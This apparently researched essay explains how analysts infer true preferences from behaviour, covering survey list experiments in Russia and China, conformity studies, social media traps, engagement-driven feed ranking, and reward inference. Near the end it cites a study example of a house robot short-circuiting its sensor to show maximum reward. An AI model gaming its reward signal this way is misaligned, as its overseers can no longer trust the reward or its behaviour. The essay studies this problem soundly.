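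On their own, the 2021 figures for Putin suggest that about one Russian in five was hiding opposition to him. But Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, both dead, lost just as much support, while Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just arrested, lost little or none, although admitting to supporting him was risky. Fear could explain the gap for Putin only if Russians were also afraid to disown Castro, Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party presidential candidate, but not to endorse Navalny. Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists undercount support, in which case Putin may be about as popular as the polls suggest and Navalny was more popular than they suggest.

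The sizes of the gaps support them. In the three placebo experiments of 2021, the lists recovered 60 to 64% of the support people expressed directly, compared with 63 to 70% for Putin in the same year. If undercounting is proportional to popularity, it explains the whole gap between Putin's direct and list support.

Another way to correct for it is to subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, this leaves 7 points of possible falsification with one pair of lists and −2 with the other. The margin of error is around 12 points, so the result is compatible with no falsification or with millions of people hiding their views out of fear.

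Both corrections assume that people undercount Putin in the same way they undercount the other politicians. Frye and colleagues concede that the error may differ between politicians in unknown ways, in which case nobody could recover Putin's popularity from these lists. They also don't know why the undercounting grew after 2015. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and Levada had taken over the random assignment, but the researchers found no sign that either change had gone wrong.

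### China, and the average across countries

Researchers have reported much more falsification in China. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% that the government worked for the people, and 86% that China's system of government was the best they could think of. In the list experiments, the figures were 65 to 70%, about 65% and just over 50%, respectively. On average, support for the regime was 28.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. Carter and colleagues consider even the list figures too high, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either.

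They contrast this gap with the much smaller one in Russia in 2015, but the later Russian experiments make that contrast weaker evidence. If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as Russian respondents did for Castro in 2021, 22 of the 28.5 points would come from undercounting.

Undercounting cannot explain their result on protest, where the list estimate was higher than the direct one. When asked directly, 64% of respondents said they would not protest, and 8% of those gave fear as the reason, which is about 5% of all respondents. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Careless answers could raise a low figure, because people who pick numbers at random average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, and that difference would be counted as 50% agreement. But about three quarters of respondents would have had to answer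 that way to produce the gap. The wording is a more likely explanation. The direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while the list allowed someone with both motives to say she was afraid. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who had both motives and were not hiding their fear.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled 30 years of list experiments on many topics. They found that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average, while the bias on most other topics is below 10 points. Pooling reduces random error but does not remove artificial deflation. Each study measures bias by subtracting the list estimate from the direct one, so any deflation of the list estimate looks like dishonesty.

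Blair and colleagues also examine when using a list is worth the loss of precision. Chance alone typically puts estimates from the Russian lists off by about 5 percentage points, and those from direct questions off by about 1. Unless people overstate their support by more than about 5 points, a direct question will usually give a more accurate estimate, even if some people lie.

### Comparing low and high pressure

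A list experiment yields a percentage for a group. To find out what one person prefers, an analyst can compare her choices under more and less pressure. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, works out what this comparison can reveal. In Ridout's model, a person has a true preference but chooses only options that a good and reasonable person might choose. She has in mind a set M of rankings that such people could hold. From any menu, she takes

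the option she truly likes best, among those that at least one ranking in M puts first

Ridout illustrates this with a 1979 experiment in which Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked people to choose between two rooms where films were playing, one of which had a stranger in a wheelchair sitting in it. People typically avoided the stranger's room when the films were different, which gave them an excuse, but not when the films were the same. Such choices can form a cycle: a person chooses film 1 alone over film 2 alone, film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger, and film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone. No fixed ranking of the three options can produce this cycle, but Ridout's model can if the person truly prefers to sit alone but cannot justify avoiding the stranger when the film is the same.

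More pressure shrinks M, because fewer rankings seem acceptable, but does not change the true preference. Ridout proves that if the low-pressure choices satisfy the weak axiom, and so reveal a single ranking, the analyst can take that ranking as the true preference: if the model fits the high-pressure choices at all, it fits them with this ranking. The choices must pass one test. If the person passes over an option that she likes at least as much as the one she takes, removing it from any larger menu that includes all the same options must not change her choice, because she must have been unable to justify it in the original menu.

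For example, suppose that on an anonymous form a woman would rather oppose the ruler than refuse to answer, and would rather refuse than support him. Asked face to face to choose between "support" and "oppose", she says she supports him. She evidently cannot justify opposition when she could express support. If she refuses when the choice is between support and refusal, the model predicts that she will also refuse when all three answers are available, so it is wrong about her if she then says "support".

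Like any private choice, the form can reveal her preference only if she trusts that it is private. A woman who opposes the ruler but trusts no pollster will say she supports him both on the form and at the door, and the model will fit her answers perfectly with support as her true preference.

The model is also stricter than Kuran's, because no amount of anger can make an unjustifiable option worth choosing. Ridout accepts that people may instead weigh how bad they would look against what they want, as the villagers do. A person's true preference in the model does not measure her welfare, because she may be better off living up to her principles, or being well thought of, than getting the option she privately likes best.

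### Working backwards from what a whole network declares

People who express opinions repeatedly may reveal more than they intend. In Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, each member of a group has an *inherent* opinion, for or against, which never changes. At each step she also makes a *declared* opinion public. Everyone hears everyone else, and the more often a person has heard her own view, the more likely she is to express it:

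odds of honesty ≈ γ × (declarations that agree with her) / (declarations that disagree)

The honesty parameter γ is greater than 1, so people lean towards the truth when the declarations they hear are evenly split.

Suppose γ is 3 and 60% of the group truly support the ruler. Declared support settles at 70%. Supporters then hear 70 declarations that agree with them for every 30 that do not, so their odds of honesty are 7 to 1 and they declare support 87.5% of the time. Opponents have odds of about 1.3 to 1 and declare support 44% of the time. Together they produce 70% declared support, so the figure sustains itself. Jadbabaie and colleagues reverse the calculation:

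true share = (declared share × (γ − 1) + 1) / (γ + 1)

With a declared share of 0.7, this gives (1.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.6.

The formula fails when the majority is large. With γ at 3, if more than three quarters of the group support the ruler, the opponents gradually give in, and declared support approaches 100%. The formula then returns 75%, whether the true figure is 76% or 99%. *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (Tang, Adler and colleagues, 2023) presents an estimator that recovers the inherent opinions even then, and in networks of any shape. This is possible because opponents still declare opposition more often than supporters do. In the group where everyone hears everyone, they do so about γ² times as often, or nine times with γ at 3.

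These methods need a value for γ, which the formula treats as known and the same for everyone. If γ were 2 instead of 3, declared support of 70% would mean true support of 57%. More importantly, whenever γ is above 1, the formula puts the true majority on the same side as the declared one. An analyst of an authoritarian regime wants to detect hollow majorities like the one in Kuran's village, but the formula rules them out whatever the poll shows.

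### Hiding a view or changing it

All these methods assume that pressure doesn't change people's private opinions. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far people would go along with a group that was plainly wrong. He seated a student among actors and had each of them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In most rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and students agreed with them about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Errors were much rarer when students could write their answers privately, so many of those who conformed must have been hiding what they saw. In interviews afterwards, however, some said they had come to think the group was right.

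Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Solomon Asch's line-judging experiment with 210 participants in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid people for correct answers, it fell to 25%. This suggests that some participants knew the right answer but didn't give it, although the money may also have made people look harder. When the groups gave opinions on political statements instead of judging lines, the rate of conformity was 38%. The researchers had no correct answer to check these opinions against, so they couldn't tell whether participants had changed their views or hidden them.

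List experiments can help to separate a change in people's real support from a change in what they are willing to admit. In *Endogenous Popularity* (2024), Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues told some Russians that Putin was less popular than before. Their support for him fell when they were asked directly, but this might have been because opposition seemed safer to admit. It also fell in a list experiment, where they had less reason to lie. List experiments can undercount support, but this matters less here because it should lower the estimates by about the same amount for people who had and had not heard the news. Buckley and colleagues conclude that some people genuinely liked Putin less, because his apparent popularity had been one of their reasons for supporting him.

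The opinion a person would hold without pressure is also not always a better guide to what is good for her. Pin and Rozzi (2026), in *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*, model people who misjudge how much effort suits them. Suppose a student would do best with 10 hours of study a week but believes 6 is ideal, while her friends study for 12. If she gives her own belief a weight of one third and her friends' example two thirds, she studies for 10 hours, whereas without the pressure she would study for only 6.

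### When there may be no view to hide

Pressure that lasts for decades may stop people from forming a view at all. Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, argues that people maintain their judgment by asking questions, such as why a rule exists, and that others see the questions but not the motive. Neighbours take questions for diligence when many people ask them, but for disloyalty when few do. Fewer people then ask, which makes the next question look worse, until most people have no considered opinion left to hide. Someone with no opinion and someone who hides hers may both repeat the official line, and Galindo-Silva shows that conduct observed in a single setting cannot establish how many people are of each kind. An anonymous survey would still record an answer from the person with no opinion, but she might have made it up on the spot.

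Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, are more optimistic about learning from conformists. They had 174 students in Germany choose between paintings and between answers to factual questions. Each student made 50 choices of each type alone, then 10 more after seeing what five others had picked. To avoid asking the same question twice, the researchers predicted how much a student would prefer one painting to another from how she compared each of them with two other paintings. Both the students' own tastes and the others' choices influenced what they chose. Students conformed more on factual questions than on paintings. For paintings, they also conformed more when an outsider saw six people's choices and could fine one of them, and less when he could reward one.

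In a simplified form of their model, a person's choice depends on her liking for A and on the shares of others who choose each option:

odds of choosing A = K × (share choosing A / share choosing B)^f

K is above 1 if she likes A better, and f is above 1 if she is a conformist, who follows majorities more than proportionally. Take a group in which everyone has K = 2 and f = 2. If more than a third start with A, the group moves towards A until everyone chooses it, and if fewer do, it moves towards B. In a group that prefers B just as strongly, the tipping point for A is two thirds. If every starting share is equally likely, the first group ends up choosing A twice as often as the second, so even a unanimous habit is some evidence of what people like. Simulations based on the students' estimated preferences also tended to settle on the option the group liked better. The simulations held tastes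 fixed over time, an assumption the experiment could not check.

A ruler can make this inference unreliable by shaping what people first believe about his popularity. If state television convinces them that 90% already support him, both groups will end up expressing support, including the one that dislikes him.

The two arguments also concern different kinds of preference. The students could quickly tell which painting they liked, and nobody disapproved of them for looking at the paintings. Judging a government takes longer, and Galindo-Silva's argument applies where other people punish those who try. Dvorak and Fischbacher ask whether people's existing tastes still show in group behaviour, so their approach doesn't help when people never formed a preference.

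How people behave after the pressure lifts could help to show whether they had been hiding their views or had never formed any. Hidden opposition should surface quickly, as it did in the village. In Galindo-Silva's model, protecting dissenters frees people to use whatever judgment they already have, but they develop new judgment only as fast as they get the chance to revise their habits. Galindo-Silva cites research showing that East Germans who had lived under denser surveillance by the Stasi, the secret police, were still less active in civic life decades after reunification. Their passivity would make equal sense if they had never got used to forming political opinions or if they had plenty and had learned not to share them with strangers.

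## Social media use: habit, fear of missing out and what users want

A student spends an hour a day on TikTok. She may enjoy the videos, or open the app out of habit, or mean to stop after ten minutes and fail. Or she may not care much for the videos but hate being the only one of her friends who hasn't seen them. TikTok's records would show the same hour in every case.

The explanations predict different responses to a change in her circumstances. A student who simply enjoys TikTok would want a lot of money to give it up and would be sorry to see it disappear. If she uses it out of habit, she should use it less after a few weeks away. If her self-control is weak, she should welcome a tool that will cut her off tomorrow. If she is there because her friends are, she should be much more willing to leave if they do too. Two groups of economists have tested these predictions in large experiments.

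### Quitting alone and quitting together

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok, Instagram or map apps for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

To find a student's price, the researchers had her choose repeatedly between keeping her account and switching it off for a sum of money. The sum rose or fell with her answers until they knew her price to within $20. If they later picked her for the study, a computer would draw an offer at random. If the offer was above her price, she would receive the full offer for quitting, and if it was below, nothing would happen. Under this rule, a student does best by answering honestly. If she needs $50 but claims to need $80, she would miss a draw of $60, which she would have accepted. If she claims to need only $30, she might end up quitting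 for $40, which is less than she needs.

The economists first asked how much money she would need to quit if nobody else at her university did. They then described a larger study, in which they would offer all the participating students at her university money to quit, and asked how much she would need to quit along with them. Finally, they asked whether she would rather that all the participating students, herself included, switched off their accounts or that nobody did. If she wanted everyone to quit, they offered her money to leave things as they were. The largest sum she would turn down is effectively what she would pay to get everyone off the app. The other students would receive the sums they had asked for, so she did not need to worry about their losses.

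| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually value a free app by asking how much one person would have to be paid to give it up. By that method, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user. But the $55 is the difference between being on TikTok and being the only one off it. We can compare these situations with one where nobody is on it by setting a student's well-being at zero when nobody at her university uses the app. If everyone who agrees to quit does so, the averages for TikTok users give her well-being in the other three cases, where she uses the app, the other students do, or both.

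| | Others use TikTok | Others have quit |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She has quit | −$79 | $0 |

She is already at −$24, and quitting alone would lose her another $55, leaving her at −$79. She is better off on TikTok whatever the others do, yet she is worse off when everyone uses it than when nobody does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish did not exist.

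Students who were not on TikTok provide a rough check on the −$79, because they already live without the app while others use it. On average, they would pay $65 to get the others off it. It makes sense that they lose a little less than the average user would, since they chose to stay away.

A student in the trap prefers being on TikTok, given that her friends are, so she isn't falsifying her preferences like a citizen who praises a ruler he dislikes. An observer would be wrong only if he concluded that she is glad TikTok exists. More data on her behaviour would not correct him, because she never gets to choose between a university with TikTok and one without it. The 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users who did not want everyone to quit gave better evidence of enjoyment than any number of hours on the app.

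The wish to keep up with friends does not easily explain why a student would still want $39 to quit TikTok after her friends had left. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may like being among the few who know the latest trends, or may value news from the wider world more than posts from classmates. Either way, a pledge to quit together would be hard to keep, because each student would have a reason to go back.

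### How far to trust the prices

Students might also pay to remove an app because they dislike technology companies or the sight of people staring at phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore asked users of map apps the same questions. These users also valued their apps less when the whole university would lose them, but the average value stayed well above zero, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps. A general dislike of technology may explain some of the fall in TikTok's value, but probably not all of it.

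Weak self-control is harder to rule out. If the student who chose for everyone went back to the app, the experiment would end for the whole university. A student who can't quit by herself might pay for such a strong reason to stay off. The economists asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. On TikTok, 40% mentioned the fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction. On Instagram the figures were 76% and 11%, so the trap is a more convincing explanation there, even though Instagram users would pay less to escape.

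The students who took part may not be typical. When asked to join a study that might require them to quit, 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined. The average value across all Instagram users could therefore easily be positive, since it is only $6 below zero among those who joined.

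The students also had to believe that everyone might quit. The economists promised to run the larger study at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students, but only about 7% of undergraduates at the average college in the sample were registered with the company that found their participants. The larger study never took place, and Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". In the Instagram survey, students on average put the chance of reaching two thirds at 45%. Those who thought it more likely were no less keen for everyone to quit, which suggests that doubts about the study did not cause the negative values.

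The results also depend on how the question is worded. Although 60% of TikTok users wanted everyone at their university to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% wanted the four-week break, while 57% preferred a world without the app. A four-week break during the summer holidays is a much smaller change than a world without the app, so a student could consistently want one and not the other.

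Not all fear of missing out is a form of social pressure. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) list several reasons why non-users might suffer as an app spreads: they may take their cues from others, face criticism for being different, or miss social news. Only the criticism depends on what other people think of them. A student who doesn't hear about a party loses something even if nobody notices her absence. Many users may not expect to lose much. The economists asked Instagram users who would prefer a world without the app how they would feel if they alone quit. Of these users, 38% described a fear of missing out, but 35% said they wouldn't mind.

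### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for habit and weak self-control in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To detect habit, the economists paid a randomly chosen quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If they had only been weighing the money against their enjoyment, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

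The participants had foreseen this. Before the payments began, they predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps afterwards. They also knew three weeks in advance when the payments would start. Anyone who took her own habits into account would have begun cutting down early, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. But the participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who plan this way. They seem to have understood habit well enough to predict its effects, but not to have considered it when deciding how much to use the apps.

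To detect weak self-control, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users could not override it immediately. Nobody was paid to set one. Someone who uses her phone as much as she intends to has no use for the tool, whether she uses her phone for pleasure or out of habit. Yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

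People sometimes accept such tools only to please a researcher, and the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the studies that raised this worry examined a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The participants who used the limits most also tended to report more trouble controlling their use. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although Allcott and colleagues accept that the tool would have had a smaller effect without the encouragement.

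### From 22 minutes to 48

The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect of weak self-control, because each day's extra use strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues' model represents habit as a stock that grows with use and fades with time:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Each period lasts three weeks. The parameter ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, controls how slowly habit fades. The larger the stock of habit, the more a person gets from another minute on the app.

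In the model, temptation makes a person act as if each unit of use brought her an extra benefit γ, which she doesn't count when she plans ahead. She expects this extra to be γ̃, which may be too low. She may pay for a limit if she fully foresees the temptation (γ̃ = γ), but she sees no need for one if she expects to follow her plan (γ̃ = 0). Participants without limits or payments used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, so they underestimated the temptation only slightly.

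Suppose temptation directly adds 20 minutes a day, and each extra minute of regular use builds enough habit to add another half minute. The 20 minutes lead to 10 more, those lead to 5, and so on, for a total of 40. Including habit in the same way raises the economists' estimate from 22 minutes to 48, or 31% of all use. The economists assume that the limits removed temptation completely. If the limits removed only part of it, the true figure is higher.

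The average hides large differences between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They warn that the figure may be different now, because the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms.

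The remaining 69% of use is not necessarily enjoyment. A student who joins Instagram because her friends are on it is using it as she planned, so she has no reason to set a limit, and Allcott and colleagues' model would count all her use as wanted. The two problems may also reinforce each other. If one student can't put her phone down, her friends miss more when they put down theirs. Allcott and colleagues' model leaves out such effects between users.

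Their figure also depends on a judgement about which of a person's wishes to respect. They treat γ as an error in the planner, but another analyst could put it in the reward function. People would then enjoy their phones more than they admit when making plans, and setting the limits would be the mistake. Both accounts fit the same screen time and limits.

The participants' reports after using their phones less give some support to the planning self. Those with limits or payments were less likely to say they had used their phones longer than intended or lost sleep because of them. Those who received payments also found it easier to concentrate. But neither group reported being significantly happier, less anxious or less depressed. The 2026 brief adds that overuse doesn't make social media harmful on balance. It estimates the loss from weak self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks,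 which is small compared with most estimates of the platforms' value to users. But those estimates of value come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to quit alone, so they leave out any harm from the trap.

### When a longer visit is worth less

Social media companies can't run an experiment on every user before choosing what to show. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that about 400 million new posts appear on Twitter, now called X, each day, and that a user reads a few hundred of them. Software chooses those few hundred mostly by predicting *engagement* (actions such as clicking, replying or lingering), which in effect treats use as preference.

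In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show that this can harm users even if the company wants only their happiness. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping that someone would take them away. Refilling the bowl would have been safer if it had held salad.

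In their model, two systems share control of a user. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. After each post, it still wants to continue with probability q. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value v from each post, but gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. System 1 acts on impulse. After each post it grabs the next one with probability p, whatever system 2 wants. Once system 2 has had enough, any further posts bring it nothing and still cost W each. Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences to be the user's real ones. On average, then,

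posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p)

If the value would be negative, system 2 does not open the app. In the next table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
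| Most tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only how many posts users view, so it would be equally pleased with the two feeds that hold users for 10 posts, although one doubles the value of a visit and the other eliminates it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how tempting its posts are, the feed with the longest visits always leaves users with no value. If users still got some value, the company could make the posts more tempting before users left. If it makes them slightly too tempting, its most engaged users suddenly quit.

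Tempting posts can be good for users if they are also more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8p, a visit is worth most at p = 0.5, where the user reads 6 posts and gains 6. Up to that point, longer visits mean happier users. But a company that made visits as long as possible would choose a p of about 0.9, where users read nearly 14 posts and gain nothing.

Because system 2 decides whether to open the app, a company might do better to measure how often people return than how long they stay. Some researchers have designed recommendation systems on this principle. This works only if people return by choice, but more than 70% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. A person in the trap would also keep returning, because staying away would leave her even worse off.

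### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter's software picked posts users would have picked for themselves. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a site for paid online work. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

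The recent tweets already reflect the user's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the sets comes from the ranking. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the recent tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Political tweets from the ranked set made readers think worse of the other side and slightly better of their own.

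Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. These reactions do not prove that the ranking failed its users, because some people enjoy an angry tweet. Participants' answers about what they wanted to see are better evidence, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the software had selected. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A company that relied on time spent would conclude that users wanted those tweets.

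The researchers also built a third feed from the collected tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own feed, but may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's politics. Nobody used this third feed, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have been happier with it or would have left for something more exciting.

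More recent work suggests that the conflict begins with users' own behaviour. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users said they held. The paper traces the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If so, a company could choose posts based on what its users click and still show them a feed that conflicts with their stated values.

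### Why asking is not enough

Ranking posts by what people say they want would not necessarily give them what they want, because people may misreport their wishes in a survey just as they do to a pollster. A man who enjoys cruel jokes about the other party may tell a researcher that he wants fewer of them because he is ashamed of enjoying them or thinks he ought to be. His clicks are the better guide to what he likes if he is only protecting his reputation, but his answer is the better guide if he sincerely wants to be a person who doesn't enjoy such jokes. Milli and colleagues' survey could not distinguish these two motives, and companies that train chat assistants on users' ratings face a similar difficulty.

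The setting may also affect how people answer. A participant who is paid to judge tweets one at a time is alert and has nothing else to do. After work, the same person might want sillier tweets without any loss of self-control. Her considered answer would then describe what she likes when she is being careful rather than what she likes most evenings.

Readers may sincerely want the extra agreement in the stated-preference feed. A feed full of posts that confirm their opinions could be bad for public debate, but it would still match what they want. The anger in Twitter's ranking may also cause harm, by worsening relations between the parties, but readers did not ask for it.

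Clicks and answers can both misrepresent what users want, so some researchers combine them. An earlier method by Milli and others counts passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value. This corrects for impulsive behaviour, but any dishonesty in the answers still affects the feed.

Another way to learn what people want is to let them set limits on their future use, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. A limit has real consequences, so people have a reason not to choose one just because it sounds good. It also takes effect only the next day, so the temptation of the moment is less likely to sway the choice. A company could let people choose today how it will rank their posts tomorrow. That choice would be better evidence of what a person wants for herself than her clicks or survey answers, but she would still be choosing only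 for herself. A student might pick the calmest feed and keep to a limit of twenty minutes, yet still be willing to pay to have TikTok gone from her university.

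## An agent with three buttons: why behaviour alone fixes no preference

Studies that use flyers, private answers or offers to quit an app all change a person's circumstances and compare what she does before and after. The comparison reveals a preference only if the researchers know how the change affected her. Stuart Armstrong isolated this difficulty in a 2017 blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, using an agent so simple that an observer can know everything about its behaviour.

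The agent, H, is in a world with three buttons. On every turn it presses either B0 or B1. Only an outsider can press the third button, X. H presses B0 until someone presses X, then B1 until someone presses X again, and so on until H shuts off. This is H's whole program, so an observer who has read it and sees when X is pressed can predict everything H does.

Armstrong offers three reward functions that H might have. If H has R0, which counts presses of B0, it wants to press B0 and X overrides that wish, as coercive brain surgery might. If H has R1, which counts presses of B1, it wanted to press B1 all along and X frees it from tiresome social obligations. If H has R2, which counts presses of B0 before X and of B1 after X, it always does what it wants and X changes what it enjoys.

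Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X after the fifth. H presses each of its two buttons five times, so it scores 5 by R0, 5 by R1 and 10 by R2. Now suppose a helper controls X instead. The helper is a person or machine that tries to get H as much of what H wants as possible. The table gives H's score over ten turns.

| When the helper presses X | Score by R0 | Score by R1 | Score by R2 |
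|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| At once | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If R0 is right, the helper should stop anyone from touching X. If R1 is right, it should press X immediately. If R2 is right, it doesn't need to do anything, because H will be equally satisfied either way.

Privacy corresponds to X in the case where 88% of people chose option A in public and 27% chose it in private. The usual interpretation is that privacy frees people from social pressure, as in R1. If A is a song that is more fun in company, privacy changes what they enjoy, as in R2. R0 could also apply, since a man on a diet may eat salad with his friends and crisps alone, and think that his friends help him do what he really wants.

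### Any reward function will fit

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, final version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann extended the problem from H to people. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, including what she would do in situations she will never meet, and how her environment works. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

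A planner, in their definition, assigns a policy to every possible reward function. It therefore describes how the person acts given what she wants, and also how she would have acted if she had wanted something else. Nobody can observe the second part, because she has only one reward function. Their first theorem exploits this:

for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

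The proof uses a planner p that ignores its reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. H may therefore wish that nobody would ever press a button. Likewise, the woman who gave five dollars at her door may loathe children's hospitals, if her planner makes her give five dollars whatever she wants.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that produces π from at least one reward function is compatible with π under some reward function. This is true by definition, but it means behaviour hardly restricts the planner either. An observer can rule out only planners that could never produce the behaviour, such as one that presses B0 whatever happens to X.

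Even if an observer rules out planners that ignore what a person wants, because they hardly plan at all, many others remain. For example, he could assume that she is perfectly rational and that her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under these assumptions, she wants to do everything she does, including what anyone else would call a mistake.

He could also reverse the signs. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

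(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Applying −p to −R cancels the two minus signs:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p always picks the best action, −p always picks the worst. A perfect maximiser of R2 presses B0 before X and B1 after it, earning a point each time. Under −R2, each of these presses loses a point, and a perfect minimiser makes the same presses because each is the worst action available. One explanation of the 88%, a dislike of A combined with a β of −1, flips both the reward and the planner in this way.

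The flip works on every pair, including the correct one. Suppose a psychologist correctly identified all of a woman's biases and her real reward function. If he negated both, he would get a second account of her that predicts the same behaviour but ranks every outcome in the opposite order. A helper that acted on the second account would do her as much harm as it could.

H's first two readings are such a pair. H presses one button per turn, so its score by R1 is always ten minus its score by R0, which means R1 ranks outcomes the same way −R0 does. In the first reading, the planner picks the better button before X and the worse one afterwards, and in the second it does the reverse.

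### At least half the worst possible regret

A helper that cannot learn what H wants might still try to limit the damage, measured as *regret*, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how far caution can reduce regret in a closely related problem, where a machine's reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Without some assumption about which signals can be wrong, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes, so it has no way to choose between them.

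The proof pairs each reward function with its complement. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and wherever the first function gives r, the complement gives 1 − r. If any error in the signal is possible, there are errors that make the two functions produce the same signal, so the robot will behave in the same way whichever is true. Over t steps, its totals under the two must add up to t. Let G be the total it earns under the first function, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn. Then

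regret under the first function = M − G

regret under the complement = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, the most that any policy could lose under the first function, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a helper that learns from behaviour, because an irrational person's policy is an unreliable guide to her reward function in the same way that a broken sensor is. If every planner is possible, then

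the helper's regret under the worst R ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any R

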